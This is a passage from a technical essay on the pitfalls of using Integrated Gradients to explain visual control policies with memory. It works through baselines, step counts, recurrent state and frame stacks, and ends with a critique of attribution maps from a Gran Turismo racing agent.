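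Both calculations satisfy completeness, but their scores sum to different totals. With image x, sensor readings s and baselines x′ and s′, the image-only scores sum to F(x, s) − F(x′, s), while the joint scores sum to F(x, s) − F(x′, s′). An engineer who ran the joint version and compared the pixel scores with the image-only total would find that they accounted for only half the command, even though the calculation was correct.

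Holding the speed fixed also removes it from the results, but speed can still matter. At v = 0.2, the pixels would receive a total attribution of only 0.2 for the same bend.

*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) uses both versions on networks that predict properties of porous crystals, and checks each against its own total. With 256 steps on one of the networks, 95% of the runs that held the other inputs fixed came within 1.5% of their total, while 95% of the joint runs came within 3.7%. So a step count that is adequate for the image alone may be too low when the sensors also vary.

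### What a baseline hides

Because of the factor (x − x′), a black pixel scores exactly zero against a black baseline. The black pixels in the tyres of the car ahead would score zero even if they made the policy brake. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this baseline blindness. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion itself would get no importance.

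*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that carries no signal and makes the output nearly zero. A black image does both in object recognition. But for a driving policy, an output of zero means holding the wheel straight, and a black frame could pass for an unlit tunnel. Chen and colleagues used an all-zero baseline for their game agents and admit that it isn't a meaningful state of the game. They suggest that such inputs may be why gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, mostly did worse than a simpler method that blanks out one feature at a time.

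The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. In the earlier example, the command went from −0.1 at the baseline to 0.7, so the scores added up to 0.8. If the baseline is instead a blurred frame that produces a command of 0.5, the scores add up to only 0.2, and the map shows what fine detail adds to a turn that the blurry shapes mostly produced.

A blurred baseline also hides some pixels, because Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that the blur leaves unchanged. In a row of three equally dark pixels followed by three equally bright ones, replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours (the end pixels count themselves twice) changes only the two middle pixels, so the other four get zero attribution.

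| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred value | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the policy responds only to the average brightness of the row, so its slope is 1/6 for every pixel. With a black baseline, each bright pixel scores 1/6, which fairly describes what the policy does. With the blurred baseline, pixels 3 and 4 score −1/18 and 1/18 and all the others score zero. The map shows an edge, although this policy has no special response to edges. In a road scene the edges are lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars, which is where most people would expect a driver to look. A blurred baseline can therefore make a map look more plausible even when the map is no more faithful to the policy.

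*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows the same kind of bias in image classifiers. The maps missed a boat's dark hull when the baseline was black and failed on blurred photographs when the baseline was blurred. Random-noise baselines gave neighbouring pixels of the same object very different scores.

The average frame of a data set can also serve as the baseline. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries it alongside black, for computer-generated scenes on a grey background. In a driving game, the average frame would contain things that never move, such as the dashboard or the car's bonnet. Those parts would score zero, and so would a stretch of road that looks like most others. Such a map helps show what is unusual about a frame, but is poor at showing what the policy uses all the time.

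Averaging the maps from many baselines avoids relying on a single one. The expected gradients method draws its baselines from the training data. Kavak and Wachinger use random noise, which needs no data. In both cases, the scores sum to the output for the real image minus the average output over the baselines.

Kavak and Wachinger conclude that averaging over noise resolves baseline blindness, which seems too strong. If the function is linear with slope wᵢ, a pixel's score against one baseline is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and its average score over many baselines is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline. Averaging over noise centred on mid-grey then gives the same scores as using one grey image, so grey pixels score zero instead of black ones. A real network is nonlinear, so some grey pixels will get a score. But asphalt is grey, so relying on that is risky for a driving policy.

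Choi and colleagues prefer to compute a baseline for each image. They change the network's weights by one step that makes it worse at classifying the image, then look for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the worsened one does. The changed image becomes the baseline. On one classifier, the rank correlation between position on the path and the network's confidence was 0.97, against 0.69 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. They regard a steady rise in confidence as a sign of a good baseline, but their procedure searches for an image on which the network has low confidence, so some of this result follows from the method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had already warned that a tiny, carefully designed change can produce a near-zero score and add its own artefacts to the map. It is also unclear what confidence would mean for a steering angle.

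Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, attributes the whole difficulty of choosing a baseline to the lack of any measure of what "missing" means, and proposes a maximum-entropy baseline to supply one. No baseline is generally accepted. A practical response is to compute the map from two or three very different baselines and put most weight on regions where the attributions keep the same sign and roughly the same size in all of them.

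### How many steps

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* approximates the integral by averaging the slope at the right-hand ends of m equal steps, at α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. This approximation can be very inaccurate when the output changes abruptly.

Consider a policy with one input that brakes when x passes 0.5:

F(x) = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The output rises from near 0 to near 1, more steeply as k grows. The slope is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals k/4. When k = 10, taking 20 steps from x = 0 to x = 1 gives a score of 0.99, which is correct to two decimal places.

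With k = 200, the true score is 1 to many decimal places. The slope peaks at 50 at x = 0.5 and is below 0.01 at x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. With 20 steps, one point falls exactly on the peak and the rest fall where the slope is close to zero, so the estimate is about 50/20 = 2.5. With 21 steps, the nearest points fall on either side of the peak, and the estimate drops to 0.16. The estimate is 1.14 with 50 steps and 1.002 with 100. Using midpoints does not fix the problem, since 20 midpoints give 0.13.

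Completeness provides a check, because we can compute the right total by running the network twice. The completeness gap is

|Σᵢ scoreᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

In the example with k = 200, the relative error is 150% at 20 steps and 0.2% at 100. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the numerator equals the numerical error in the sum of all the scores. When the frame and the baseline produce almost the same command, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage becomes very large. The error in units of steering is more useful in that case.

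A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different pixels can cancel. For example, when both inputs of F = sigmoid(200(x₁ − 0.5)) − sigmoid(200(x₂ − 0.5)) move from 0 to 1, the true scores are 1 and −1, but twenty steps give 2.5 and −2.5. The gap is still zero, because these scores sum to zero and the output doesn't change.

Doubling the number of steps reveals this, since at 40 steps the scores fall to 1.32 and −1.32. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, correlates the map at m steps with the map at 2m. But correlation ignores scale, and in this example it would be 1. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* compares the scores themselves and accepts a score as stable if it changes by no more than about 5% between two step counts.

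The usual 20 to 300 steps aren't always enough. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* started with 300 for each image and used up to 30,000 when necessary. Choi and colleagues give an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/m and grows with the curvature along the path, but it is too loose for choosing m. For the braking function with k = 200, the bound guarantees 5% accuracy only after about 38,500 steps, although 100 are plenty. It makes more sense to raise m for each frame until both the gap and the individual scores settle, because consecutive frames can differ in how close they are to an abrupt change in the policy.

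### Images the policy never met

More steps can't help if the path runs through unrealistic images. Halfway along the path, the policy receives the frame at half brightness if the baseline is black, or two overlaid pieces of track if the baseline is another frame of the game. Slopes at these images count as much as slopes near the real frame, although the policy may never have trained on anything similar. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one classifier's confidence rose so irregularly along the ordinary path that its rank correlation with position was only 0.28.

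Researchers have proposed many fixes, and each has a drawback. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, which removes speckle. When SmoothGrad is combined with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the average output for the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, which may differ from the total for the real frame. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (Dunion and Albrecht, 2024) uses a variant on robot policies, averaging the squares of the scores over five noisy copies. Squaring makes the strongest regions stand out, but it discards the signs, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

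Guided IG changes the path by moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first at each step. According to the review of such methods in *FRInGe* (2026), this helps it avoid sharply curved and saturated regions. Because the path now depends on the network, each output has its own path and linearity fails. Pixels that match the baseline still score zero.

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. In the limit, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the starting image is a uniform field of the average colour. Blurry frames are arguably more natural than dimmed ones, and a pixel can get a score even if it ends with the value it started from. But pixel values no longer change in only one direction. A black number on a white car on a dark road starts dark, brightens as the car takes shape, and darkens again as the number appears.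 Such a pixel can score negatively even if the output never falls when any pixel brightens, which breaks a guarantee that the straight line provides. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also adds coarse structure before fine, so it is open to the same objection.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but averages over baselines placed along it. If the baselines are evenly spread, this is equivalent to multiplying the slope at each position α by α, so the slopes at the dimmest images get very little weight. The scores then sum to F(x) minus the average output along the path. For the steep braking function, that total is 1/2, although the output changes by 1.

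*IDGI* (2023) criticizes how all these methods calculate their scores. Suppose the output has a slope of 1 with respect to both x₁ and x₂, and a small step raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ by 0.1. The output doesn't change, yet the inputs score 0.1 and −0.1. *IDGI* treats such scores as noise and removes them, which often makes the maps cleaner for classifiers. But a car on the left may push the steering one way while a barrier on the right pushes it back by the same amount, and an explanation of the steering should include both.

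The most elaborate repairs use a generative model to keep the path among realistic images. Zhang and colleagues took this approach, and Kavak and Wachinger tested it on three image collections and two classifiers. They first separated the effect of the path from that of the baseline. When the endpoints are fixed, changing the path can only redistribute the scores among pixels. If the output is a sum of separate effects, one per pixel, the path has no effect on the scores, so it matters only where pixels interact.

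They then replaced the curved paths of two generative models with straight lines between the same endpoints. For one model, the straight lines did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, the straight lines did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the remaining 25. They also shuffled the baselines that the models had computed for each image. This should have worsened the results if matching each baseline to its image mattered, but it improved them on the deletion test in all 12 settings.

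| Method, in the tests of Kavak and Wachinger | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.61 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.61 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.53 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.48 |
| Curved path from the better generative model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.58 |
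| Straight line from one noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.53 |
| Straight lines from 16 noise images, averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.40 |

Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how much confidence remains, and insertion puts them back in the same order. The last row used 16 times as many gradients as a single straight line, so the row above it gives a fairer comparison. That row also beats the curved path on all three measures.

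The tests probably make black baselines look worse than they are. They replaced each deleted pixel with the average colour of the training images, which is much closer to the centre of the noise than to black. Deleting a black pixel therefore changes it a great deal, even though a black baseline gives it no score. The tests also used image classifiers, so the ranking may not hold for a policy. Still, the result is a good reason to try several baselines with a straight-line path before training a generative model of racing frames.

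### From scores to a picture

Each pixel has three scores, one per colour channel, which must be combined into one value for the map. If the scores are 0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.1 for blue, their sum is zero and the pixel doesn't show up. The sum of their absolute values is 0.6, which may make the pixel one of the brightest in the map. Adding the signed scores preserves completeness, while adding absolute values shows every pixel where the colours matter, even if their effects cancel.

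Dropping the signs of the attributions can hide a finding. In the retinal images of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the rims of the lesions scored positively (green) and their interiors negatively (red), which suggested that the network relied on the boundary. In absolute values, rim and interior would have merged into one bright region. The problem is worse for steering, because a pixel that pushes left and one that pushes right would look the same.

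*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) counts this kind of processing and the choice of output among the factors that confound comparisons between methods. One method can appear to beat another because the comparison uses absolute values for one and signed values for the other.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* displayed its scores for photographs of ordinary objects by multiplying each photograph by its scores. This creates another blind spot, because a black pixel stays black however high its score, even with a well-chosen baseline. Drawing the scores over a faint grey copy of the frame avoids this.

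Scale matters as much as colour. Dunion and Albrecht split their robot policy's internal features into a part shared by all cameras and a part private to each, and mapped the two separately. The private scores were much smaller, so they drew the two maps on different scales to keep both readable, and said so. Without that warning, a viewer would assume that two equally bright maps showed equal influence. The same problem arises in a video if the software rescales each frame's scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. A frame whose largest score is 0.004 then looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 0.4, and a flicker in the map may come only from the rescaling.

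Thresholds can hide most of the explanation. A 64 by 64 frame has 4,096 pixels, so a map that shows only the top 1% displays 41 of them. Suppose those 41 score 0.005 each and the scores of the whole frame sum to 0.8. The visible pixels account for about 0.2, and the hidden pixels account for the other 0.6, at an average of about 0.00015 each. The map then shows a few crisp spots on the car ahead but leaves out three quarters of the total score for the steering command.

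## Tracing an action back to earlier frames

If we hold a policy's memory fixed and vary only the newest image, Integrated Gradients divides that image's contribution to the action among its pixels. The map leaves out whatever the policy carried over from earlier images. To include it, we have to make the earlier images inputs to the calculation. How we do that depends on whether the policy uses a stack of frames, a recurrent state or a context window.

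### Stacked frames

A stack of four 64 by 64 colour frames is a single input of 49,152 numbers. The formula applies unchanged, with one baseline for the whole stack and all four frames moving together along the straight line from baseline to input. Splitting the scores by frame gives four maps, whose scores together sum to the change in output.

Chen and colleagues traced actions back to earlier frames for an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. The agent's input is the last two frames, each made of six grids of zeros and ones that mark where the game's elements are. On a board of 20 by 11 tiles, that makes 2,640 inputs. They used 50 steps from an all-zero baseline to the actual input. Halfway along, every 1 in the input is replaced by 0.5, a value that never occurs in the game.

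The simplest policy that needs a stack of frames is a motion detector, F = x_t − x_{t−1}, where x_t is a pixel's brightness now and x_{t−1} its brightness one frame ago. If the pixel is 0.8 in both frames, nothing has moved and the output is 0. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the pixel +0.8 in the current frame and −0.8 in the previous one.

Both scores are correct. They sum to 0, and blacking out either frame alone would change the output by 0.8. The lamp post had no net effect on the action, but someone who sees it highlighted in both maps will probably conclude that it did. If the maps show absolute values, the viewer can't see the cancellation. In signed maps, it appears as opposite colours at the same spot in neighbouring frames.

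Adding each pixel's scores over time removes the false alarm and still gives the right total when a pixel changes. A pixel that goes from 0.3 to 0.8 scores −0.3 and +0.8, which sum to the output of 0.5. When the car is moving, however, the same pixel may show a rival car in one frame and asphalt in the next, so the sum combines the scores of two different things.

Another solution is to describe the two frames by their average and their difference. The detector depends only on the difference, which is 0 for a static pixel, so the average and the difference both score 0. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) similarly extends Integrated Gradients to give scores in a different domain from the input data.

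We could also use a frozen stack as the baseline, with the current frame copied into every slot. Pixels that don't change between frames then score zero, and the map shows what movement added to the action. However, the whole current frame also scores zero, even if the steering depends heavily on it.

So a sequence has no obvious "blank" baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) faces the same problem with weather and climate models, and suggests using a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the purpose of the explanation. For a racing clip, the equivalent of another run might be a clip of the same corner on a lap without the rival.

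Frames can also duplicate one another. Suppose a policy brakes if a rival is visible in either of two frames, so that F = a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 when the rival is visible and 0 when it isn't. With the rival in both frames, F = 1. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a = b = α, so the slope for a is 1 − b = 1 − α, which averages 0.5. The same is true for b, so each frame scores 0.5.

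Yet deleting either frame alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough, while deleting both takes it to 0. Removing one frame at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters. With n duplicate frames, each scores 1/n, so ten views of the same rival would get 0.1 each, and a row of ten faint maps could represent the strongest evidence the policy has. Here the sum over time is more useful than the individual maps, which are misleading. For the motion detector, the sum removes a false alarm but also hides the policy's comparison of two frames, so it makes sense to show both the row of maps and the total.

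### Moving frames together or one at a time

Integrated Gradients gives the two duplicate frames equal credit because it changes them together. Other procedures divide the credit differently. In the table, both frames go from 0 to 1, and so does the output.

| Procedure | Scores (older, newer) when either frame is enough: a + b − ab | Scores (older, newer) when the policy needs both: ab |
|---|---|---|
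| Move both together | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Move one while the other keeps its real value | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Move the older frame first, then the newer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Move the newer frame first, then the older | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Moving one frame while the other keeps its real value breaks completeness, since the scores sum to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Moving the frames in sequence preserves the sum, but the scores then depend on which frame moves first.

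There can still be a reason to move one element at a time. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, a paper on language models, Enguehard (2023) worried that when every word of a sentence fades in at once, the blended sentence can mean something different from the original. The method moves a single word from a neutral "mask" to its real value while keeping all the other words at theirs. Each word's scores then sum to the effect of restoring that word, but the scores for the whole sentence are not guaranteed to sum to the overall change in the model's output. On one sentiment classifier they were off by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

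The word-by-word method also multiplies the running time by the number of words, about 25 in those sentences. Enguehard therefore compared 10 steps per word with 250 steps of the ordinary method, which take about the same time. Removing the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.373 with the word-by-word scores and 0.352 with the ordinary ones. That gain is modest, and on another model and data set the ordinary method did slightly better on two of three measures.

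Interpolating one frame at a time makes a single frame fade in from black while its neighbours stay bright. A network that detects motion may respond strongly to that flicker. Fading in the whole clip together preserves the direction of every movement but shrinks the differences in brightness. I expect neither sequence to resemble anything from training.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent policy receives one frame per step, so the earlier frames aren't inputs to the final computation. We can make them inputs by writing out all the steps. Starting from a state h₀, the network computes h₁ = f(x₁, h₀), then h₂ = f(x₂, h₁), and so on up to h_T, from which it computes the action. Substituting each line into the next gives

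a = F(x₁, x₂, …, x_T, h₀)

This is an ordinary function of T frames and a starting state, in which the same weights appear T times. To find how the action responds to frame t, we multiply the slopes of all the steps in between:

∂a/∂x_t = ∂a/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} × … × ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂x_t

Backpropagation through time computes this product backwards from the action. For Integrated Gradients, we blend all T frames with their baselines at one position α, run the network forward from h₀ to step T, and backpropagate from the action to every frame. We repeat this at each position and compute the scores as before. With 20 positions and 32 frames, explaining one action takes 640 forward steps through the network and 640 backward steps. Lee and colleagues used this method to trace their racing agent's actions to earlier frames.

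The program has to recompute the recurrent states at every position. If it reuses the states saved during the real drive, the gradient stops at the newest frame and every earlier frame scores exactly zero. The maps for those earlier frames are then blank even if the policy remembers what was in them.

### The starting state

The starting state h₀ causes a subtler problem. Suppose a leaky memory keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds the new frame, so h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + x_t, and the action equals h_T. If every frame has the value 0.5, the memory settles at 5, and so does the action. If we then attribute the action to the last 16 frames, using a black baseline, their scores sum to only 4.07. The missing 0.93 comes from h₀, which holds what remains of all the frames before the clip. More integration steps won't close this gap.

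In general, if h₀ keeps its real value throughout, the frames' scores sum to F(x, h₀) − F(x′, h₀), where x is the real clip and x′ the baseline clip. This total makes sense for measuring what these 16 frames added, but the comparison is with an agent that has the memory of a real race and then sees only the baseline clip. To compare with an agent that also has a blank memory h₀′, we need the total F(x, h₀) − F(x′, h₀′), and the frames' scores fall short of it by F(x′, h₀) − F(x′, h₀′).

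One remedy is to treat the state as an input and move it from h₀′ to h₀ along with the frames. For the racing agent, this adds 512 scores that don't correspond to pixels, but their sum can be shown beside the maps, labelled "from before the clip". In the leaky memory, the sum is 0.93 for every path. In a real network, the state and the frames interact, so the split between them depends on the path, as it did for a bend and the car's speed. The scores also depend on the choice of h₀′. A vector of zeros is convenient, but the network may encounter it only at the start of a race.

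Alternatively, we can run the network on baseline frames until its state settles, and start both the real clip and the baseline clip from that state. Completeness over frames then holds exactly, but the scores are now for an action of 4.07, while the agent's action was 5. This is acceptable when the clip is long enough that the starting state has little effect on the action. We can check this by running the real clip from both starting states and comparing the actions.

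The only way to avoid the choice is to go back to the beginning of the race, where the state has the same fixed value in every run. In a ten-minute race at ten steps a second, that means going back through up to 6,000 frames.

Lee and colleagues trained the racing agent's recurrent layer on sequences of 32 steps, with 16 steps to warm up the state. Performance was slightly worse when the warm-up began from zeros instead of the state saved during driving. So 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds of video, probably restore most of what this agent needs from its memory, though a small average loss in performance doesn't rule out a large difference in a particular map.

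### Forgetting and saturation

In a row of past-frame maps, the oldest are usually the faintest, either because the policy no longer retains information from those frames or because the method misses an influence that is still there.

The leaky memory forgets earlier frames, so a faint map for an old frame is correct. A frame from 20 steps back has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Because this memory is linear, the gradient, the Integrated Gradients score per unit of brightness and the effect of blacking out the frame all give this value.

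Rescaling each map separately would hide this forgetting, so all the maps in a row need a common scale. Even on that scale, many faint frames can together contribute a lot. After a long run of identical frames, those at least ten steps old supply 35% of this memory's output, although none has a weight above 0.35. Printing each frame's total score under its map makes their combined contribution visible.

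In trained networks the rate of forgetting varies from step to step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) analyses the LSTM, a recurrent layer with a "forget gate" that sets what fraction of the old memory survives each step. In the product of slopes, only the factors that link one state to the next depend on the frame's age. If the weight matrices are small enough, the parts of those factors that pass through them shrink towards zero, and what remains is proportional to the forget gate. A gate at 0.9 leaves 12% after 20 steps, while one at 0.99 leaves 82%.

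A policy can still remember an early frame when the gradient for that frame is small. Suppose its memory switches on when a rival appears and then stays on. Let x be how clearly the rival shows in an early frame, and let the memory hold sigmoid(20(x − 0.5)) unchanged until the action. At x = 1, the stored value is almost 1 and its slope is about 0.0009. A gradient map of that frame would be almost black, yet removing the rival, which takes x to 0, would drop the stored value to almost 0.

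Integrated Gradients with a baseline of x = 0 gives the frame a score of 0.9999, because the path crosses the point where the memory switches on. If the baseline is instead a blurred frame in which the rival still shows at 0.8, the memory is switched on along the whole path and the score drops to 0.002. A blank map of an early frame is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the baseline removes the object completely. Ismail and colleagues found that gradient maps of trained LSTMs were blank over stretches of the input that the network had clearly used.

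Gates cause another difficulty for Integrated Gradients because their values depend on the frames. Suppose frame 1 puts a value of 1 into memory, and at each of the next 20 frames the memory keeps a fraction 0.5 + 0.49x_t of what it holds. When every x_t is 1, the memory keeps 99% per step and the final output is 0.82, but when the frames are black (x_t = 0), it keeps only 50% per step. Integrated Gradients brightens all the frames together from black, so along the early part of the path the memory loses almost all the information from frame 1.

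Frame 1 then scores 0.08, and the 20 later frames share the other 0.74. Over 90% of the credit goes to frames that contributed no information and only preserved the memory. Blacking out any one of them would halve the output, so their credit isn't an error, but it would mislead someone looking for the moment when the policy detected the rival. Holding the later frames at their real values and varying only frame 1 gives frame 1 the full 0.82, so that version is worth running too.

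### A context window

A policy with a context window processes its earlier frames again at every step, so in principle the calculation is the same as for a stack. There is no starting state, and the scores within the window add up to the whole change in output. Some transformers, however, store results from before the window, and these need the same treatment as h₀.

An encoder usually compresses each image into one or more vectors before the transformer combines them. We can carry the gradients back through the encoder to the pixels, or stop at the vectors and report one score per frame. The two methods may give different totals, because the encoder doesn't necessarily turn a black image into a vector of zeros. A program that stores the vectors to save time must recompute them for every blended image, or the gradients never reach the pixels.

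A transformer's attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other, but they may not show which earlier frames influenced an action. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) tested attribution methods on systems that recommend an item from a user's history, using a coefficient that is strongly negative when a method ranks past events faithfully. Integrated Gradients scored below −0.9 on two transformer designs in every setting. Tracing attention scored +0.93 for one transformer on one data set, which means its ranking was nearly reversed. Past purchases or clicks are simpler than images, so the result supports scores per frame better than maps of pixels.

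A frame also stops affecting the action abruptly when it leaves the window. Suppose the action is the average of the last three frames, with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so the action is 0.5. At the next step another 0.3 arrives, the 0.9 drops out, and the action falls to 0.3. A row of maps for the new action gives each frame a score of 0.1 and doesn't show that the action fell because the 0.9 dropped out.

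In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, the change in output equals the sum of the new inputs' scores, plus the changes in the scores of inputs present in both windows, minus the old scores of the inputs that dropped out. In the example this is 0.1 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.2. When subtracting scores, we have to match frames by the time the camera took them, because the newest frame in one window is the second newest in the next.

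### Other paths through a sequence

Several methods designed for sensor readings and medical records change the path. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that scaling a whole sequence up from zero keeps the relations between time steps intact all along the path, so the method doesn't measure the effect of breaking them. They also object that the scaled-down sequences may be unlike anything in the training data.

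The method keeps random parts of the sequence at their real values and moves the rest from zero toward theirs. It averages each point's score over the cases in which that point moved. Each retained part is a continuous segment of a single measurement, so some stretches of history stay whole. The method draws a new random selection at each position on the path, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

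In the two-frame examples, if each frame has an even chance of staying at its real value, the duplicate frames score 1/4 each, and two frames that the policy needs together score 3/4 each. Both scores are halfway between those from moving the frames together and those from moving them one at a time. They sum to 0.5 and 1.5, although the output changes by 1 in each case, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not satisfy completeness. The motion detector's scores stay at +0.8 and −0.8, because in a linear function an input's score does not depend on which other inputs move.

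For their main test, they trained a recurrent network to predict deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of 32 measurements. They removed the highest-scoring points one by one and added up the size of every change in the prediction. Earlier tests removed many points at once, which lets positive and negative effects cancel and so favours methods that find effects of only one sign.

After 50 removals, the total was 0.366 for TIMING, 0.342 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.204 for the best of the methods designed for time series. The first two each had a standard error of 0.021. Retaining random points instead of segments gave 0.354, so the segments account for about half of TIMING's small gain over Integrated Gradients. Across six data sets, that gain ranged from 1% to 110% and was largest on simulated boiler data.

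The more robust finding is that ordinary Integrated Gradients beat the specialised methods by a wide margin. But on artificial data where the relevant points were known, some specialised methods located them better than either ordinary Integrated Gradients or Jang and colleagues' method. Jang and colleagues reply that a network may not rely on the points that generated the data.

It isn't clear that the segments would help with video. A segment of one measurement in a medical record follows a single quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure over several hours, while a segment of one pixel in a driving clip shows whatever passed that spot. Retaining runs of whole frames would be closer to the original idea, but the published tests don't cover it.

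Kim and colleagues address unrealistic inputs differently. Their method, SWING, explains the change between two outputs, using an earlier window of real data as the baseline and a path that runs through the real windows in between. On video, each frame would fade into the next, and a blend of two neighbouring frames is far closer to a real image than a frame at 10% brightness. SWING averages over four of these paths so that the scores sum to the change in output. A pixel that stays constant throughout scores zero.

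In their experiments, SWING outperformed the 14 existing methods they had adapted to the task. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) later found no such advantage in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, where they tested their own implementation of SWING on a detector of faults in simulated data-centre temperatures. For 50 changes in the detector's output, they removed up to eight of the highest-scoring readings and measured how much the change shrank. On average, it shrank by 0.024 with scores from ordinary Integrated Gradients and grew by 0.015 with scores from SWING.

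The two tests fill in removed readings differently. Kim and colleagues replace a reading with the one before it, which is close to SWING's baseline of an earlier window. Rajkumar and colleagues replace it with zero, the baseline of the ordinary method. Each method did well on the test that resembled its own baseline, so the disagreement may come more from the tests than from the maps. For a driving policy, repeating the previous frame removes the latest movement but leaves the road in place, while replacing the frame with zeros removes both.

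## What the maps showed in a Gran Turismo racing agent

Lee and colleagues give the most detailed published example of Integrated Gradients on a visual policy with memory. They mapped the current image and earlier ones for their Gran Turismo agent. They also cite a test of highlighted pixels and report what happened to agents without memory, so we can check their readings of the maps against other evidence.

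The agent races well enough to be worth explaining. It started each test race last among 20 cars and had four laps to reach the front. The maps come from Spa-Francorchamps, a hilly Belgian circuit. The agent did better there than a human player with several world titles, and about as well as GT Sophy, an earlier agent that receives exact data on the track and the other cars.

### How the maps were made

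To make the maps, Lee and colleagues used a blurred copy of each 64 by 64 frame as the baseline, replacing every pixel with the mean of the 7 by 7 block around it. They computed gradients at 20 images between the blurred frame and the real one, and displayed the pixels corresponding to the "top 90%" of attribution values.

That blur is wide for such a small image. If a distant rival covers 3 by 3 pixels of plain road, the blur leaves 9/49 (18%) of its contrast, so the rival almost disappears from the baseline. A nearby rival that covers 20 by 20 pixels stays plainly visible. If it is all one colour, the blur doesn't change the 196 pixels in its middle, so they score zero. The map therefore shows roughly how a distant car's presence affects the action, but for a nearby car it shows the effect of its sharp outline.

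The paper omits some settings, including which output the scores explain. Lee and colleagues write that the scores measure each pixel's contribution to the "output action", but the action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle and brake. If they added the two, a shadow that raised the steering output by 0.2 and lowered the throttle output by 0.2 would score zero. If they explained only steering, the maps would not show what made the agent brake.

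They also don't state how many past frames the calculation covered (training used 32 steps at a time) or what state it started from. If it started from a state saved during the race, the maps leave out everything the agent remembered from before the clip. They don't report the completeness gap either, although 20 integration steps is at the low end of the usual range. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) used 500 on an image classifier.

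"Top 90%" could mean the highest-scoring pixels that together make up 90% of the total score, which might be a few hundred, or it could mean all but the lowest-scoring tenth, which would be about 3,686 of the 4,096 pixels. The first seems more likely, because the second would highlight nearly the whole frame.

### Shadows, treelines and earlier frames

When other cars were close, the maps highlighted their lower parts and their shadows. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the agent was looking for a chance to overtake. On straights, the maps highlighted the vanishing point, the treeline and the skyline, which the researchers interpret as landmarks that help the agent locate itself and anticipate turns. The maps highlighted lane markings only occasionally. The researchers suggest that markings are a less reliable cue, because their appearance depends on the car's position across the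 track and other cars can hide them.

These readings go beyond what the scores measure. A high score on a shadow means the detail there changed the action, compared with the blurred frame. The agent might have been judging a gap, but it might also have been avoiding a collision or following the other car through a bend. A signed map of the throttle would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, if the shadow lowered the throttle, caution would be a better explanation than an attempt to overtake.

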